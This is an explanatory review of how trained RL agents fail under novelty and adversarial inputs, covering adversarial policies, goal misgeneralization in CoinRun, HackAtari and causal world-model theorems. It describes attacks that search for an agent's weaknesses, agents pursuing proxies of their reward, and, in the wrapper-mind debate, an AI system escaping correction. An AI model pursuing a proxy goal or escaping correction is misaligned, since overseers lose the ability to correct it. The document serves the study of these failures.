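# How brittle trained agents are under novelty and adversarial inputs, and whether people share their weaknesses

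## What do novelty, adversarial input and brittleness mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle if it does well under familiar conditions but tends to fail abruptly when those conditions change. Engineers have trained AI systems that play some board and video games better than people do, and others that steer simulated robots or recognise objects in photographs. Some of these systems perform badly after a change that a person would hardly notice, or after an opponent has searched for a weakness.

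The two main research questions are whether learning to cope with new situations in training makes a system robust, meaning that it keeps up its performance when conditions change, and whether people fail in the same ways. The answers depend heavily on what counts as new, as an attack and as a failure.

### Agents, policies and training

An agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions, and its users judge it by the results. For example, a delivery robot observes a town through its cameras and acts through its motors, and its users judge it by the parcels it delivers. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In most current work, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers.

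Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The agent acts, the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward, and a training algorithm changes the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximise the sum of rewards over time. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, writes this sum as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The delivery robot might earn a point for each parcel and lose ten for each collision. The agent receives rewards only in situations that occur during training, so training does not directly correct what the policy would do in other situations.

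In a variant for games called self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, often older ones, so its opponents improve as it does. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated wrestlers, runners and footballers that another team had trained this way, in pairs, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Because the opponent is part of the training environment, the agent learns to handle the positions that opponents of that kind produce.

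### Novelty within and outside the training range

The training range is the set of situations that the training environment can produce, including those the agent didn't encounter. For example, Procgen is a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from a number called a seed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers train an agent on 200 randomly chosen levels and then test it on everything the generator can make. The 200 levels are a sample of the training range, which is the generator's full output. A test level is usually new to the agent, but it is still within the training range because the generator could have produced it during training.

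Suppose the delivery robot was trained in a simulator that lays out streets at random but never floods them. The robot now comes to a street where a bend, a skip and a row of parked cars are arranged in a way that never came up in training. This is novelty within the training range, meaning that the agent has not met the situation but its training environment could have produced it. Next the robot comes to a street under half a metre of water, which hides the kerb, reflects the sky and changes how the wheels grip. This is novelty outside the training range, meaning that the training environment could not have produced the situation, or would have done so with negligible probability.

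Whether a situation is novel depends on how the agent was trained. If the simulator had included floods, the same wet street would fall within the training range. Statisticians make much the same distinction when they ask whether test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Kirk and colleagues apply it to driving, where a company may be able to train a vehicle only in certain cities or weather but still need it to work in others.

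Novelty within the range can still be hard for an agent. Kirk and colleagues cite several studies in which policies trained on a single fixed environment failed as soon as the experimenters changed the random seed. A common measure is the generalisation gap, the average score on the training levels minus the average score on the test levels. A gap of zero proves little by itself, since an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both. Kirk and colleagues also point out that, outside the range, it is easy to construct cases in which no agent could transfer its skill without prior knowledge of the new situation. Any success there must come from something the new situation shares with the old ones.

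### Definitions of novelty in open-world research

Research on agents for "open worlds", where unforeseen things happen, has produced its own definitions of novelty. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded much of this work through a programme named SAIL-ON. According to *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical-reasoning tests for such agents, the programme defined novelty as any situation that violates the explicit or implicit assumptions in an agent's model of the outside world. The computer scientist Pat Langley instead described novelty as a transformation of elements in the environment, without reference to any agent. Balloch's definition adds an element of time, describing a novelty as a sudden, previously unseen change that is impossible to anticipate and turns one environment or task into another.

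Most of these researchers hold that novelty is relative to an agent. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, give the example of a mass spectrometer, which is new to a diabetes patient but familiar to the doctor who uses it. They 
and *RAPid-Learn* (2022) define something as novel only if the agent has not experienced it and cannot work it out from what it knows. Others use a numerical test. In *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021), an input is novel when a score of how much it differs from the training data reaches a set threshold. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, likewise compare the state of the world with everything the agent has experienced, including anything it has not retained, and the task determines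 which differences count.

If novelty is whatever an agent cannot work out, then the unfamiliar street stops being novel as soon as the robot can handle it, and it makes little sense to ask whether an agent can cope with novelty without further learning. Defining novelty by the training range avoids this problem, because an engineer can tell from the simulator's settings whether it could have produced a flood, without first finding out what the robot can infer. However, this definition doesn't show whether a novelty matters.

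Goel and colleagues sort novelties by their effect on the task. A prohibitive novelty is one the agent must understand to succeed at all, as when a bridge closes and a self-driving car has to discover what a car ferry is. An obstructive novelty makes some action fail, as when a delivery robot's wheels spin in water. A beneficial novelty could be a new footbridge that shortens the robot's route. A nuisance novelty is a change that the agent gains nothing by knowing about, such as freshly painted letterboxes.

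### Adversarial examples and adversarial policies

The rain that caused the flood would have fallen whether or not the robot could cope. Adversarial inputs, by contrast, are ones that someone has searched for and kept because they cause failure.

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a system misjudges it. For example, a vandal might try one sticker after another on a lamp post until a robot mistakes the post for open road. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, even if the alteration is large or there was no original to alter. They classify attacks by the limits on the attacker. In some cases people must not be able to detect the change. In others the change can be noticeable as long as the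 content survives, as when pirates crop or re-film a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past an automatic copyright filter. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

For images, researchers usually state the limit as a perturbation size, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. Computers commonly store a pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel of brightness 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other pixel may also change by up to 8. Changes of about this size can make a network name the wrong object in a picture that looks unchanged to a person.

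Attackers who lack access to the system they want to fool may build the attack against another system and hope for transfer. Transfer occurs when an attack built against one system also works on another, which can be a person. Gilmer and colleagues note that camouflage and disguise already deceive human observers, so people are susceptible to hostile input too. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train a system on attacks against it so that it learns to withstand them.

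An attacker can rarely edit the images from a robot's camera, but can step in front of the camera. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular agent fail, using only moves that the rules allow. Gleave and colleagues held the agent under attack (the victim) fixed, treated it as part of the environment, and rewarded a new agent for beating it. In one game, a simulated humanoid must run past a blocker to a finish line. The adversarial blocker stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker trained by self-play, and it needed less than 3% of the victim's training time. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions that made the runner lose control. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games.

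The same study also compares adversarial opponents with merely unfamiliar ones. Gleave and colleagues set the victims against opponents that moved at random or lay motionless, which the victims would hardly ever have met in self-play. These opponents won less than 1% of games in the running contest and in sumo wrestling. In a penalty shoot-out, however, they won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so unfamiliarity alone explains some of the failures there.

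### Average-case and worst-case performance

Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. The two can differ by almost 100 percentage points. For example, a system that fails on exactly one input in a million is 99.9999% accurate on inputs drawn at random, but 0% accurate against an opponent who can find that input and present it every time.

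Ordinary testing is a poor way to find the second figure. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and needs about three million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that being confident a failure rate is below some value takes at least as many trials as one divided by that value. A carmaker that tolerates one crash per 100 million miles must therefore drive at least 100 million miles to show that its cars meet that limit.

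Searching for failures can find them in far fewer episodes than random testing. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and random testing took a median of 110,000 episodes to produce a fall. They then built a predictor of failure from records of earlier, clumsier versions of the same agents, used it to pick the most dangerous of many random starting poses, and ran only those. The median dropped to 33 episodes. Every pose came from the environment's own distribution, so an input can be adversarial, in the sense that someone searched for it because it was likely to cause failure, and still lie well within the training range.

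Rare errors can also lie close to ordinary inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a search along the spheres found some. On the inner sphere, these were on average only 0.18 away from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They also proved that if a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, however the errors are arranged. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For one error in a million and n = 500, this bound is 4.75/22.4, or 0.21. Real photographs do not fill a sphere evenly,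 and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, concludes that this mechanism alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

### Brittleness and its standard

Brittleness can be defined more strictly as a sharp fall in performance after a change that leaves the task equally easy by some stated standard. Without the condition about difficulty, every failure at a harder task would count. Boult and colleagues give the example of a cart that must move left and right to keep a pole upright. An agent that kept using the old gravity or the old pole length in its calculations balanced the pole just as well after either had changed, so it was not brittle to those changes. When they made the push on the cart too weak to counter gravity, the pole fell, but this was not brittleness either, because no policy could have kept the pole upright.

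Some standards don't use people as a reference. Balloch builds small grid worlds with doors and keys, and compares the shortest solution before a change with the shortest solution after it. The shortest solution stays the same length if a door that needed a yellow key now needs a blue one, but gets longer if the door now needs two keys. This standard doesn't account for the need to discover the new rule, since the agent isn't told about it. A person would also try the yellow key first, but would learn from the failure, whereas Balloch notes that most systems stop learning once they are deployed.

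Usually, though, people judge brittleness by a human standard, often without saying so. Suppose a dry street of the same length runs beside the flooded one. The best route is no longer than before and a person would take it, so a robot that drives into the water is brittle by either standard. If every street is flooded, a human courier would be stuck too, so the robot's failure doesn't show that it is brittle. Now suppose the robot's policy locates the edge of the road by the grey of the kerb, and the town paints its kerbs blue. People walk on as before, so the robot looks very brittle when it swerves into the road. But the paint removed the only cue its policy relied on, so the change was large for the policy even though it barely affected the cues people use to find their way.

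## Why might an agent that copes with novelty in training be expected to be robust?

An agent that copes with novelty in training might be expected to be robust outside it because it is less likely to depend on a single cue. The robot that swerves when the town paints its kerbs blue had learned to rely on one cue, and nothing in its training discouraged this because every kerb in the simulator was grey. Its engineers could vary the kerb colour, weather, street plans and traffic. If they varied these enough, no single cue would work everywhere, and an agent that still did well would presumably have learned something more general.

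### The argument in four steps

One version of the argument comes from *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a post on an online AI alignment forum, and from the discussion below it. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose abilities all serve one fixed goal. The post claims that sufficiently varied training pushes an agent towards this design, with the training reward as its goal. It also claims that the agent would then pursue that goal at the expense of everything else, but this second claim doesn't bear on robustness.

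The author accepts that simple habits are often faster than planning and work just as well, and that a calculator can do arithmetic without pursuing anything. The case for something more depends on variety:

1. The training environment is so varied that the agent cannot store a suitable response to every kind of situation in its limited memory.
2. An agent that does well there must therefore work out new responses at run time, meaning while it is acting. Training favours whatever does well, so it builds machinery for producing new responses.
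3. New responses raise the agent's reward only if they serve the same goal across situations, so training also points the machinery at that goal, or at something close to it.
4. The machinery can work on a situation the agent has never met. The agent should therefore hold up in new situations, including ones its training environment could not have produced.

The first three steps are based on the author's replies to a critic. The author doesn't set out the fourth separately, but describes the ability to generalise to unfamiliar environments as more or less synonymous with general intelligence.

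If 40 yes-or-no facts describe the delivery robot's situation, such as whether it is raining and whether a car is parked ahead, there are 2⁴⁰ possible situations, or about 1.1 trillion. A table of responses with one byte for each situation would fill more than a terabyte, and each further fact would double its size. But an agent doesn't need a table. The rule "stop if someone is in front of you" covers half of all the situations, and a neural network can learn many such rules. Variety therefore forces an agent to work things out at run time only if no small set of rules is good enough, which is true of some environments but not all.

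The fourth step uses "novel" in two senses. In training, the agent meets novelty only within the training range, but the conclusion also covers novelty outside it. The conclusion follows only if the agent's run-time mechanisms also work on material that was absent from training.

The author also concedes that training would not aim the machinery perfectly, and that the agent would end up pursuing a proxy, meaning something that correlates with the reward in training but is not the same thing. This weakens the third step. More varied training should bring the proxy closer to the reward, because each added scenario rules out some of the goals the agent might have had, but the proxy can still diverge from the reward in a situation that training left out.

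### Objections from the critics

A critic in the same discussion replied that the argument avoids the problem of generalisation by moving every situation into the training range. The space of situations outside that range is practically unbounded, and training gives the agent feedback on only a tiny region. If ten yes-or-no facts beyond the robot's 40 matter in real streets, and the simulator holds each of them fixed, then only one in 1,024 of the possible combinations lies within the training range. To do better, the designers would have to foresee which facts the agent will encounter.

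The critic also doubted that we can infer much about real training from the limit of perfectly varied training. Getting near that limit might take a trillion episodes, and the agent's habits might set long before then. Constant randomisation might also keep the policy from settling on any consistent behaviour. The critic further objected that the argument risks being true by definition. If we take every agent that pursues the wrong thing as evidence only that its training wasn't varied enough, then "varied enough" just means "varied enough to produce the right agent", and the claim no longer predicts anything.

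Another objection is that varied training does build flexible machinery, but the machinery doesn't need a fixed overall goal. An agent could have a collection of habits, each tied to a kind of situation, and plan temporarily when a habit calls for it. The critic's example is a habit of responding to an unfamiliar context by thinking about how to get back to a familiar one. A delivery robot with this habit would back out of the flooded street and try another. It would look robust as long as some streets were familiar, but if none were, the habit would give it nothing to aim for.

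The critic compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them an attraction to food and other things that used to go along with having descendants, rather than a general wish to have as many as possible. It also gave them an ability to plan for almost any aim. The post's author replied that people spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers, when natural selection was still shaping them, and that training would similarly have time to correct an AI system's planning machinery before the system could escape correction. Even with that extra time, the human case still counts against the third step, because people plan flexibly in surroundings their ancestors never met, often for ends that selection did not favour.

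### Two policies with the same training score

Behaviour within the training range also doesn't determine what an agent will do outside it, because different policies can behave identically in every situation that training covers. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and scores a point if it reaches a prize, which is always at the right-hand end during training. The policies "go to the prize" and "go right" both score 100%, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

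Now suppose the experimenters place the prize at random on either side of the start. "Go to the prize" still scores 100%, while "go right" scores 50%. If they always place it on the left, "go right" scores 0%. Repeating the test with the prize on the right could never have revealed this difference.

Varied training helps here. If the prize is on the left in one training episode out of a hundred, "go right" scores 99%, and the one failure gives training at least some error to correct. But variety removes only the coincidences that the designers thought to vary, so the same problem remains for every other feature that always goes along with the prize. If the prize is always gold, an agent may learn to go to whatever is gold, and it would then go to a gold door handle when the experimenters make the prize silver.

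The wrong policy can involve a lot of skill. If the corridor contained pits whose positions kept changing, an agent that goes right would have to learn to jump pits it had never seen, and it might still jump them perfectly while heading for the wrong end. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument could both be true of this agent, since it copes with novelty and its machinery produces new responses at run time. But those responses serve a goal that matched the reward only in training.

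The two policies earn the same training score, so which one the agent learns must depend on something else. One possible factor is the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. If "go right" is easier to learn than recognising a prize, the agent may well learn it first, and switching policies would then not raise its score. The argument from variety doesn't show which policy is easier to learn.

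### Regret and world models

Researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with theorems. These rest on two notions, regret and a world model.

An agent's regret is the expected score E[U] of the best possible policy π\* minus that of the agent's own policy π in the same situation. In the corridor, "go right" has a regret of 0 when the prize is on the right and 0.5 when its side is random. When every street is flooded, the delivery robot's regret is 0 because no policy could have done better.

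A world model is an internal representation that an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. A robot with a world model could predict that driving into deep water will stop its motors, and so avoid the water without trying it. A causal model also represents which things cause which others. It consists of a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. It can be used to work out what happens if someone intervenes to change one of the variables.

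The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often said to prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem technically proves only that some best controller responds in a fixed way to each state of the system, which could be trivially true. They credit this criticism to John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents. Wentworth and Alex Altair, another researcher in the field, have also asked more generally whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Selection theorems are attempts to answer this question by proving that any agent selected for some kind of success must have some property.

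### The theorem of Richens and Everitt

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision on the basis of what it observes. They describe the environment as a set of variables connected by causes, and a change to the environment as a shift, σ. A shift alters a variable without consulting the others. For example, it might fix the variable at one value, add a constant to it or add random noise. Σ is the set of all such shifts, including random mixtures of them, and π_σ is the agent's policy under shift σ. The theorem assumes that, for every σ in Σ,

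E[U] under π_σ ≥ E[U] under the best policy for σ, minus δ.

Suppose the agent's regret never exceeds δ, whichever shift occurs. By the theorem, anyone who knows the agent's policies under all the shifts, and how the task is scored, can then recover an approximate causal model of the environment. Each probability in the recovered model differs from the true one by at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered model is therefore exact for everything that affects the agent's score when the agent has no regret. If there is some regret, the recovered graph may lack arrows for weak causes.

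The result holds for almost all environments, except those where the probabilities happen to cancel exactly. It also requires that the best decision depend on the state of the environment, since an agent that can do well by always making the same decision doesn't need to know anything about the environment.

The agent's policy takes σ, which specifies what has shifted, as an input alongside its observations, as if someone told the robot that the street ahead is under half a metre of water. Richens and Everitt defend this choice by arguing that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier task does. This is sound for their purpose of showing what a robust agent must know. However, an agent in a real street has to notice the change for itself, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent with a good causal model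 would do so.

### The painkiller example

Richens and Everitt's presentation of the paper uses the example of a medical assistant to show why adapting to shifts takes causal knowledge. The assistant learns to diagnose a disease from records of patients' symptoms, treatments and actual illnesses. The patients in these records took painkillers when they felt ill. A new user then explains that they take painkillers all the time because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. Taking painkillers was a sign of the disease in the records, but it isn't for this user.

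Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and 180 of them take painkillers, as do 80 of the 800 healthy patients. Leaving other symptoms aside, 180 of the 260 patients on painkillers (69%) are ill, so the best policy is to diagnose the disease in everyone who takes painkillers and in nobody else. This policy is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients and has zero regret.

Now doctors prescribe painkillers to everyone. The painkillers don't cause the disease, so 20% of patients are still ill, and the best policy is to call everyone healthy, which is right 80% of the time. An assistant that keeps its old policy calls everyone ill and is right 20% of the time, so its regret rises from 0 to 0.6.

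The records alone don't show which diagnosis is right after the change, because they would look the same if painkillers caused the disease. In that case, prescribing them to everyone would make 69% of patients ill, and "ill" would be the better diagnosis. An assistant that chooses correctly must therefore have information about the direction of cause and effect, or be lucky. Luck could explain success under one shift, such as a ban on painkillers, where "healthy" would be the best diagnosis in either case. But it can't explain success under every shift in a large set, because the right decision under some of them depends on which causal model is true.

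The proof also recovers the probabilities from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a researcher tells the assistant that everyone is on prescribed painkillers and that an accident has infected a random fraction q of all patients. If the ordinary rate of illness is p, the share of patients who are ill is q + (1 − q)p. The best diagnosis switches from "healthy" to "ill" when this share passes one half. With p = 0.2, the switch comes at q = 0.375. A researcher who doesn't know p, but sees the assistant switch at 0.375, can solve q + (1 − q)p = 0.5 and get p = 0.2 without looking at patient records.

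An assistant with a little regret gives a less exact answer. If δ is 0.04, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.35 and q = 0.40, so the researcher's estimate of the rate of illness will fall between 17% and 23%. As δ shrinks towards zero, this range narrows to the true rate.

### Whether success in training leads to robustness

The theorem assumes that an agent has low regret under every shift in a large set, and implies that its policies contain a causal model. The argument from novelty can't assume this robustness, because it has to show that success in one training environment leads to it. The medical assistant had no regret on its training records but still failed after the first change.

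Richens and Everitt acknowledge this limit, writing that agents trained to maximise reward across many environments have an incentive to learn a causal model but can't learn it if their training data don't determine it. The theorem can therefore also support the critics. An agent whose policies don't contain a good enough causal model must have more than δ regret under at least one of the shifts, however well it did in training.

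A companion theorem in the opposite direction supports the argument better. Richens and Everitt prove that an exact causal model is enough to work out the best policy for a much wider class of shifts than those in Σ, and for other goals defined on the same variables. With an approximate model, the regret grows in proportion to the model's error. So if training covers every shift in Σ and the agent does well under all of them, its policies contain enough information to handle many shifts that training never included.

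This argument shows that the information is enough to work out a good policy, but the agent might not use it that way. The argument also covers only changes to variables that were already in the model. Richens and Everitt say that adding or removing variables doesn't fit naturally into their framework. A first flood may be such a change for a robot whose simulator contained no water.

The premise is also more demanding than a high training score. Training usually rewards average performance, whereas the theorem requires low regret under each shift separately. An agent can do almost perfectly on average and still fail completely under one rare shift, which random testing is unlikely to find.

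The recovered model may not be a world model in the ordinary sense. The theorem concerns what someone could work out from the agent's decisions, so an enormous table listing the right decision for every shift would satisfy it, even though the table predicts nothing. Step 1 of the informal argument includes a limit on memory that the theorem lacks, and this limit is one reason to doubt that a real agent could contain such a table.

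Some direct evidence of models inside networks comes from a 2022 experiment, cited by Richens and Everitt, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is good evidence that training on a simple task can produce something like a world model. But Othello has a small board and fixed rules, and the altered positions contained no new kinds of piece.

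Finally, the 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't change the environment in ways that affect the score. Diagnosing a patient qualifies, but driving a robot through a town doesn't, because each movement changes what the robot faces next. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and three colleagues proved a related result for agents that act over many steps. An agent that reliably achieves a wide enough variety of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. This result also assumes broad success, so it leaves open whether any particular training will produce that success.

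### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, more varied training should reduce an agent's regret under changes absent from training. To test this, researchers can train the same kind of network in a narrow environment and a broad one until both agents handle new situations within their own training range equally well. They can then change something that neither environment varied. If the broadly trained agent's performance drops less, that supports the argument. An equal drop would mean that the added variety helped only within the training range.

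If the argument is right, an agent trained with two cues that always appeared together should follow the one that earns the reward when they are separated, as the rule "go to the prize" requires. The critics expect the result to depend on which cue was easier to learn. These predictions can be tested in CoinRun, a platform game. An experimenter should record where the agent goes as well as its score, because the score alone may not distinguish an agent that has lost its skill from one that skilfully reaches the wrong place.

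Machinery that works out new responses at run time should also help an agent recover from mistakes. A robot that drives into deep water once may have lacked information. If its motors still work and it can remember what happened, it should then try another street. If an agent repeats its mistake under these conditions, that is evidence against step 2, at least for that kind of situation.

Deliberate attacks test a stronger version of the argument, that varied training protects an agent even in its worst cases. If the stronger version is true, an opponent should find it hard to beat a broadly trained agent by searching for its weaknesses. If a search using little compute did find a reliable way to win, the stronger version would be false for that agent. A weaker version, that varied training leads only to good average performance in unfamiliar situations, could still be true.

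These results would mean little if supporters could explain away every failure by saying that the training should have been more varied. So researchers need to state before the test how much variety they consider enough and which changes the agent should then withstand. They also need to measure both regret and the raw score, so that a task no policy could have managed doesn't count against the agent.

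## How do trained agents and people cope when a familiar task is changed?

A familiar task can change without anyone meaning to cause trouble, such as when a town repaints its kerbs. Researchers can study such changes by training an agent on a video game, altering the game, and testing the agent on the altered version. If people find the altered game no harder than the original, added difficulty can't explain a drop in the agent's score.

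### Simplified Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered games for the Atari 2600, a home console that researchers have long used to test reinforcement learning. They had no access to the games' source code, so they overwrote values in the console's memory during play. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations of 33 or more games. Some variations only change colours, while others remove a difficulty, for example by stopping the traffic on a road that the player has to cross.

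Agents trained with six methods, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, each learned one original game from 200 million frames, about 926 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second. They then played 32 variations of 17 games with no further training.

For comparison, people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The analysis covers 128 people, although another passage in the paper gives 134.

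These are some of the average scores that Blüml and colleagues report, before and after the change:

| Game | Change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite | Drifting ice floes line up and stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
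| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | New maze layout | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong | Opponent freezes while the ball approaches the player | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |

People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, dropped slightly on one, and dropped clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. Most of the agents' scores collapsed. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the DQN agent crossed 27 times per game, but it typically didn't cross once when every car was parked. IMPALA held up best of the six methods, but its performance still dropped by more than half on 10 of the 15 games.

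A few variations did help the agents. In StarGunner, a shooting game, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies stood still. So the agents could benefit from an easier game when their learned habits still worked in it.

### The shortcut in Pong

Pong is a tennis game in which each player moves a paddle up and down and the first to 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so PPO's score of 18 corresponds to a 21 to 3 win.

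The built-in opponent moves its paddle toward the height of the ball. The paddle's height is therefore a good guide to the ball's, and an agent can play well by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Following either one earns the same reward in training, as "go right" and "go to the prize" do in the corridor.

In the variation, the opponent freezes whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The ball is still visible and the agent's paddle works as before, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is. PPO's score dropped to −15, equivalent to losing 6 to 21.

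Blüml and colleagues measure such changes against a player that presses buttons at random. If M is a player's average score and R is the random player's, the performance change is

[(M after − R after) − (M before − R before)] / |M before − R before|.

A random player scores about −20.6 in both the original and changed versions of Pong. PPO's advantage over random play fell from 38.6 points to 5.6 after the change, a loss of 85%. People's advantage rose from 5.4 points to 8.4, a gain of 55%. IMPALA lost only 10% of its advantage, so trained agents don't inevitably rely on the shortcut.

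Maps of the pixels that most influenced PPO's choices highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly, so they did not reveal the shortcut. Researchers found it only when they changed the game.

A drop in score may come from a shortcut of this kind, or the part of the network that processes images may simply fail on the altered picture. To separate the two explanations, Blüml and colleagues tested agents that receive a simplified picture containing only the objects on the screen. When the player's boxer turned red in a boxing game, ordinary PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, while one of these agents stayed at 96. Image processing therefore explains the failures after colour changes. But when the ice floes in Frostbite stopped moving, every agent of this type still dropped to almost nothing, so a better view of the objects was not enough.

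### How far the human results support the comparison

The human players had some advantages. They read a description of the game and its controls, and the study's example page states that all the cars have stopped. They also played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice. Some of their improvement may come from practice or from knowing about the change, but neither explains why the agents did worse than before.

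The percentages can also mislead when people have little skill to lose. In the boxing game, people averaged −2.75 on the original and −0.93 after the colour change, both worse than the random player's 1.5. Under the formula, this is still an improvement of more than 50%.

In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, human beginners lost 37% of their advantage over random play, while an improved version of DQN lost 67%. Even after this larger loss, the agent's raw score was 1,412, about twice that of the beginners.

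The agents were also narrow by design, each trained on a single game that hardly varied. Under the argument from variety, such agents should be brittle, so HackAtari supports the argument's starting point more than it tests its conclusion. Testing the conclusion would require agents with broader training.

### Training on more levels

In CoinRun, the player jumps over pits and avoids enemies to reach a coin, and a program generates the levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on unseen ones. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on unseen levels than on their training levels, and a smaller gap remained at 16,000.

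Some of the same researchers then created the 16 Procgen games, described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Agents generally had to train on 500 to 1,000 levels before they began to do well on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 to do as well on new levels as on the training levels. An agent with a small training set can apparently memorise what to do on each level, but this stops working as the set grows.

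These experiments support the argument from variety, but only for novelty within the training range, because the same generator made the training and test levels. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin to random places after training. The agents still jumped over pits and avoided enemies on new levels, but they often ran past the coin to the end.

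The critics of the argument had predicted this kind of failure. Training on thousands of levels with the coin in its usual place had not prevented the mistake, but the agents made it much less often when the researchers placed the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels.

### Training on many kinds of task

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, varied the task as well as the levels. Its *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and the rules of the game. One task might be to hold a purple sphere while staying out of an opponent's sight. The final agents had trained on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

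DeepMind then tested the agents on games it had kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward on every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for a person. When an agent had no ready solution, it often moved objects around until it reached a state that satisfied its goal. This resembles the run-time problem-solving that the argument from variety predicts.

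A later DeepMind agent, AdA, had to discover hidden rules, such as that two objects turn into a third when they touch (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). It had several attempts at each task. Its network's weights stayed fixed, but it remembered earlier attempts and used them to do better on later ones. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA and human players both improved from attempt to attempt, at about the same rate.

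In both studies, "held out" meant that the agent had not trained on that particular task. The test tasks used the same physics, controls, kinds of object and goal format as the training tasks, so their novelty was mostly within the training range, although that range was enormous. The results show that broad training can produce agents that adapt to new combinations of familiar elements. They don't show what XLand agents would do if someone changed an element that had always stayed the same, as HackAtari did with the traffic in Freeway.

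### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of AI reasoning, built its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 from turn-based puzzle games meant to be new to any player. The games come with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments.

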